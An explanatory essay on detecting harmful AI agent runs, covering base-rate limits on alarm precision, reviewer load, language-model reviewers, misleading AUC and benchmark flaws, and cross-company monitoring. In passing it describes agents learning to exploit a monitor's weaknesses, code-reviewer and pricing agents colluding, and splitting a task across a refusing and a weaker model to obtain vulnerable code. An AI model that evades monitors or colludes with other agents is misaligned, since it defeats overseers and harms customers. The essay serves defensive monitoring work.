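Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, of which 100 are harmful. A detector finds 90% of the harmful runs and has a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only 0.9% of its alarms are true. An analyst would have to read about 112 alarms to find one harmful run.

If π is the share of runs that are harmful, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

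precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

For half of the alarms to be true, the number of false alarms would have to fall to 90, the same as the number of true alarms. The false positive rate would then be 90 / 999,900, or about 0.009%, roughly 110 times lower than 1%. Better recall would hardly help, because finding all 100 harmful runs at a 1% false positive rate would only raise precision from 0.89% to 0.99%.

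*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this argument to computer security. The fallacy is to ignore how rare something is when judging a positive result. In the paper's medical example, a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

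Axelsson then considered a small computer network that produces a million audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records are intrusive. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be true. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records at the same false positive rate, 58% of its alarms are true. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, at most about 2% of alarms are true.

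Axelsson expected an operator who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. He doubted that even detectors based on written rules could reach one false alarm in 100,000 while catching more than half of the intrusions, because normal activity occasionally breaks almost any rule. Making a rule more general, so that it catches more variations of an attack, also produces more false alarms.

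Axelsson acknowledged that his base rates were assumptions. The rates for AI agents are uncertain too, since companies rarely publish failures they find internally. The table shows how much the base rate matters for the detector in the first example, with a million runs in each row.

| Share of runs that are harmful | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
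| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 10 | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

The detector looks excellent if one run in ten is harmful, but harmful runs that frequent would be a much more serious problem for the company than false alarms.

Even at the lowest base rate, an alarm raises the probability that a run is harmful almost 90-fold, from 0.01% to 0.89%. This makes alarms very useful for deciding which runs to read first, but a probability of 0.89% is far too low to justify shutting down an agent automatically.

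#### Pooling alarms from related runs

The base-rate problem is less serious when harmful runs are concentrated in one place. Suppose the million runs come from 1,000 customer accounts with 1,000 runs each. A normal account produces about 10 false alarms, with a standard deviation of about 3. If all 100 harmful runs belong to one account, that account produces about 99 alarms and is easy to find. If they are spread over 100 accounts, each of those accounts produces about 10.9 alarms, which is within the normal range.

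Pooling assumes that false alarms are independent, but they may cluster. A security firm that legitimately tests software for weaknesses might trigger the detector on many of its runs, and its account would then stand out as much as an attacker's.

Checking smaller units at the same false positive rate produces more false alarms. If a detector checks each of a run's 100 steps at a false positive rate of 1%, and false alarms are independent across steps, about 63% of normal runs will raise at least one alarm. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to steps, runs or accounts.

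### Checking the alarms

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the 10,089 alarms in the example take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under such pressure trust automated results too much and begin to approve requests by reflex. Adding agents increases the load. Nguyen and colleagues describe a five-agent workflow in which a single operation produces five separate approval requests.

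Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the queue exceeds it. Automatic rules could handle low-risk, easily reversed actions. A company can also add known failures to the queue and measure how many its reviewers catch. This seems especially worthwhile when real failures are so rare that a careless reviewer could go unnoticed for months.

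#### Language-model reviewers

A language model can now read an agent's instructions and its log, then explain which instruction the agent broke. This is much of what Sommer and Paxson's operators lacked in 2010. At ten seconds per alarm, a model would need 28 hours to review all 10,089 alarms, and several copies could work in parallel.

It is less clear whether such reviewers are accurate enough. In the LumiMAS study, a language-model review removed about 60% of false alarms, which would leave 4,000 false alarms in this example. For half of the remaining alarms to be true, the reviewer would have to remove 99.1% of the false ones without dismissing any true ones. A current model would probably do better than the one in that study. Vaid's language models worked well at confirming cheats, but they had a precise written definition to apply.

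Suppose a better reviewer dismisses 99% of false alarms and keeps 90% of true ones. That leaves 81 true alarms and 100 false ones, so 45% are true. An analyst could easily handle 181 alarms. But a reviewer that dismisses 99% of ordinary harmless runs may dismiss a smaller share of the harmless runs that reach it, because these are the ones that looked strange to the detector. If it passes on 20% of them, there are 2,000 false alarms and only 4% of the alarms are true. A company therefore has to test its reviewer on alarms the detector has raised, not on a random sample of normal runs.

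Reid and colleagues add that a language-model judge may make the same mistakes as the agents it evaluates, or agree with them too readily. If developers train agents against its verdicts, the agents may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Running monitors on a different model, as Anderson advises, should reduce shared mistakes, though models from different companies can still have the same blind spots.

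#### Waiting for more evidence

An operator can also wait before acting on an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that responding to every alarm is costly while ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and analyses policies based on waiting times. If the detector could check each run three times independently, acting only when all three checks raised an alarm would leave about 73 true alarms and one false one. However, repeated checks of the same agent are seldom independent, because whatever made it look strange the first time is likely to do so again. Waiting also gives a harmful agent more time to act, so this approach is better for slow or reversible harm.

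All these calculations assume that nobody deliberately changes their behaviour to avoid detection, and a capable attacker might.

### How a high AUC can hide false alarms

The detector in the example would look very good in a research paper. Suppose the scores are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and the mean is 0 for normal runs and 3.61 for harmful runs. A threshold of 2.33 then gives 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and the AUC is 0.995. Raising the threshold to 3.97 would make half of the alarms true, but the detector would then find only 36 of the 100 harmful runs.

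The AUC is misleading here because nearly all the false positive rates it covers are too high for practical use. Axelsson noted that the curve of recall against the false positive rate must rise very steeply at its left edge. In the example, the region where at least half of the alarms are true lies in the leftmost 0.01% of the plot, which is too narrow to see.

A detector with a much lower AUC can be more useful. Suppose half of the harmful runs score higher than every normal run, while the other half have the same distribution of scores as normal runs. The AUC is 0.75, but with a threshold above every normal score, the detector finds 50 of the 100 harmful runs with no false alarms. This may happen when a detector is very good at recognising one kind of harm but unable to distinguish other kinds from normal runs.

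A company choosing a detector would learn more from the number of harmful runs the detector finds within a fixed number of alarms. When harm is rare, estimating this number requires many normal runs. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below 0.009%, a tester would need about 33,000 normal runs with no false alarms. LumiMAS's test sets had 100 normal logs each, so even a result with no false alarms could only have shown that the rate was below about 3%.

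### Point adjustment and flawed data sets

Some published scores are unreliable because of how researchers calculated them. Anomalies in a time series often last for many time steps, and an operator usually needs only one alarm to start investigating. Many researchers therefore use "point adjustment", which counts every point in an anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any of them.

This gives detectors credit for long anomalies that they hit by luck. For example, in a series of 10,000 points with one anomalous stretch of 1,000, a detector that flags 1% of all points at random flags, on average, 10 points inside the stretch and 90 outside it.

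| Scoring method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each point counted separately | 10% | 1% | 0.02 |
| With point adjustment | 92% | 100% | 0.96 |

The random detector gets a nearly perfect score because it is almost certain to hit a stretch of 1,000 points at least once. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that random scores could match or beat published detectors under this rule. Counting incidents instead of points would be fairer. The random detector would then have found one incident and raised 90 false alarms.

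The data themselves can be at fault too. Wu and Keogh (2021), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*, describe four problems with popular data sets:

- Many anomalies are so obvious that a single line of code can find them.
- Anomalies are unrealistically common. In some NASA series, one labelled anomaly covers more than half of the test data.
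- Some labels are wrong.
- Anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, perhaps because many machines run until they fail. A detector that always picks the last points can therefore do well.

Network data have had similar defects. Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data for Network Anomaly Detection*, found that one field in the packet headers took certain values only in attack traffic. This was an accident of the simulation, so a detector could score well by learning a pattern that would be useless on a real network. Axelsson had a related concern about DARPA's 1998 evaluation, because developers had received training data very similar to the test data. The systems' low false positive rates therefore did not show that they would cope with unfamiliar traffic.

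These flaws make the detectors' scores weak evidence that they were good, though some of them may have been. Tests on AI agents could have the same problem if the planted attacks share wording or timing that real attacks would not have.

### Records that several firms hold

Within one company, having the data depends mostly on good record-keeping. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each running copy of an agent its own identity and recording its actions under that identity. If several agents share an account, nobody may be able to tell afterwards which of them did what. The technology for linking agents to an accountable owner already exists, so a company can probably monitor its whole system if it wants to.

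Detecting unusual joint behavior is much harder when the agents belong to different companies, because each company sees only its own logs. The two code reviewers from earlier each approve half of all changes, but both approve 41% of them. If they worked for different companies, each company would see only that its own agent approved half, and neither could discover that both agents approved the same change more often than the 25% expected from independent decisions.

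#### What the firms would need to share

How much data firms have to share depends on the anomaly. Totals are enough to detect a change in an average. Suppose a group of 50 agents is split equally between two firms, and each agent's anomaly score rises by half a standard deviation. If the scores are independent, each firm sees a shift of 2.5 standard errors, below the threshold of 2.81 for checking 20 teams. Together they would see a shift of 3.5 standard errors, which is above it. Each firm only needs to share its number of agents and the sum of their scores.

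To monitor the code reviewers, the firms would need a list matching each change to the decision on it, but not the code or the agents' messages. Detecting false information or a hidden instruction might require the messages. Firms are least willing to share those records, since they may contain customers' data and trade secrets.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recommends research on monitoring that protects privacy, using techniques such as calculations on encrypted data and proofs that a company is running the model it claims to run. It also proposes monitoring whole networks of agents, for example by measuring how often AI systems interact and whether they form clusters. It does not explain how to tell a normal value of these measures from an abnormal one, and it does not cite the Chandola survey.

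Hammond and colleagues point out that outsiders and other AI companies whose agents are involved may lack the information needed to detect emergent behaviour. They expect private companies to invest too little in shared tools for monitoring and reporting incidents, because a company pays the full cost of such a tool while much of the benefit goes to others. This underinvestment may justify government support.

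Some harmful combinations of models would go undetected even under a perfect agreement between companies. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that does not. Each model alone generated vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts, but the combination did so in 43%. The capable model's provider would see only the harmless-looking parts of the task. The weaker model was a version of Llama 2, which people can run on their own computers, so there might be no company log of the rest.

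#### Agreements between firms

Reid and colleagues propose that companies whose agents share a marketplace or other environment sign an agreement to share monitoring data. The companies would also need a common system of agent identities and a shared log that shows any tampering. Each company would sign its own agents' records, which commits it to those records but doesn't prove that they are true.

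The agreement would have to make sharing compulsory, because a firm may profit from the behavior the monitor is meant to detect. If sellers' agents collude on prices, customers pay more, and the sellers who hold the best evidence have little reason to hand it over.

Competitors have some precedent for pooling information. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which Swift (the bank messaging network) and 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Competitors pooling information to monitor AI agents would face much the same privacy problem.

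On the open internet, nobody can require every agent's owner to sign an agreement. Agents could instead look for others that follow the same voluntary standards, but Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure for this, such as identity registers and reputation systems, is "not widely established". Most proposals for monitoring across companies have therefore not been put into practice.

Existing security guidance is also incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks on how well they cover 193 threats to multi-agent systems. The best, from the software security organisation OWASP, reached 65.3%, and the frameworks were weakest overall on the unpredictability of agents' behaviour. The 65.3% probably overstates OWASP's coverage, because it seems to be an average score of 1.96 out of 3, and a framework that covered nothing would apparently still get 1. A language model produced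 the list of threats and one specialist did an initial review, so the list is better evidence of which threats are possible than of which are common.
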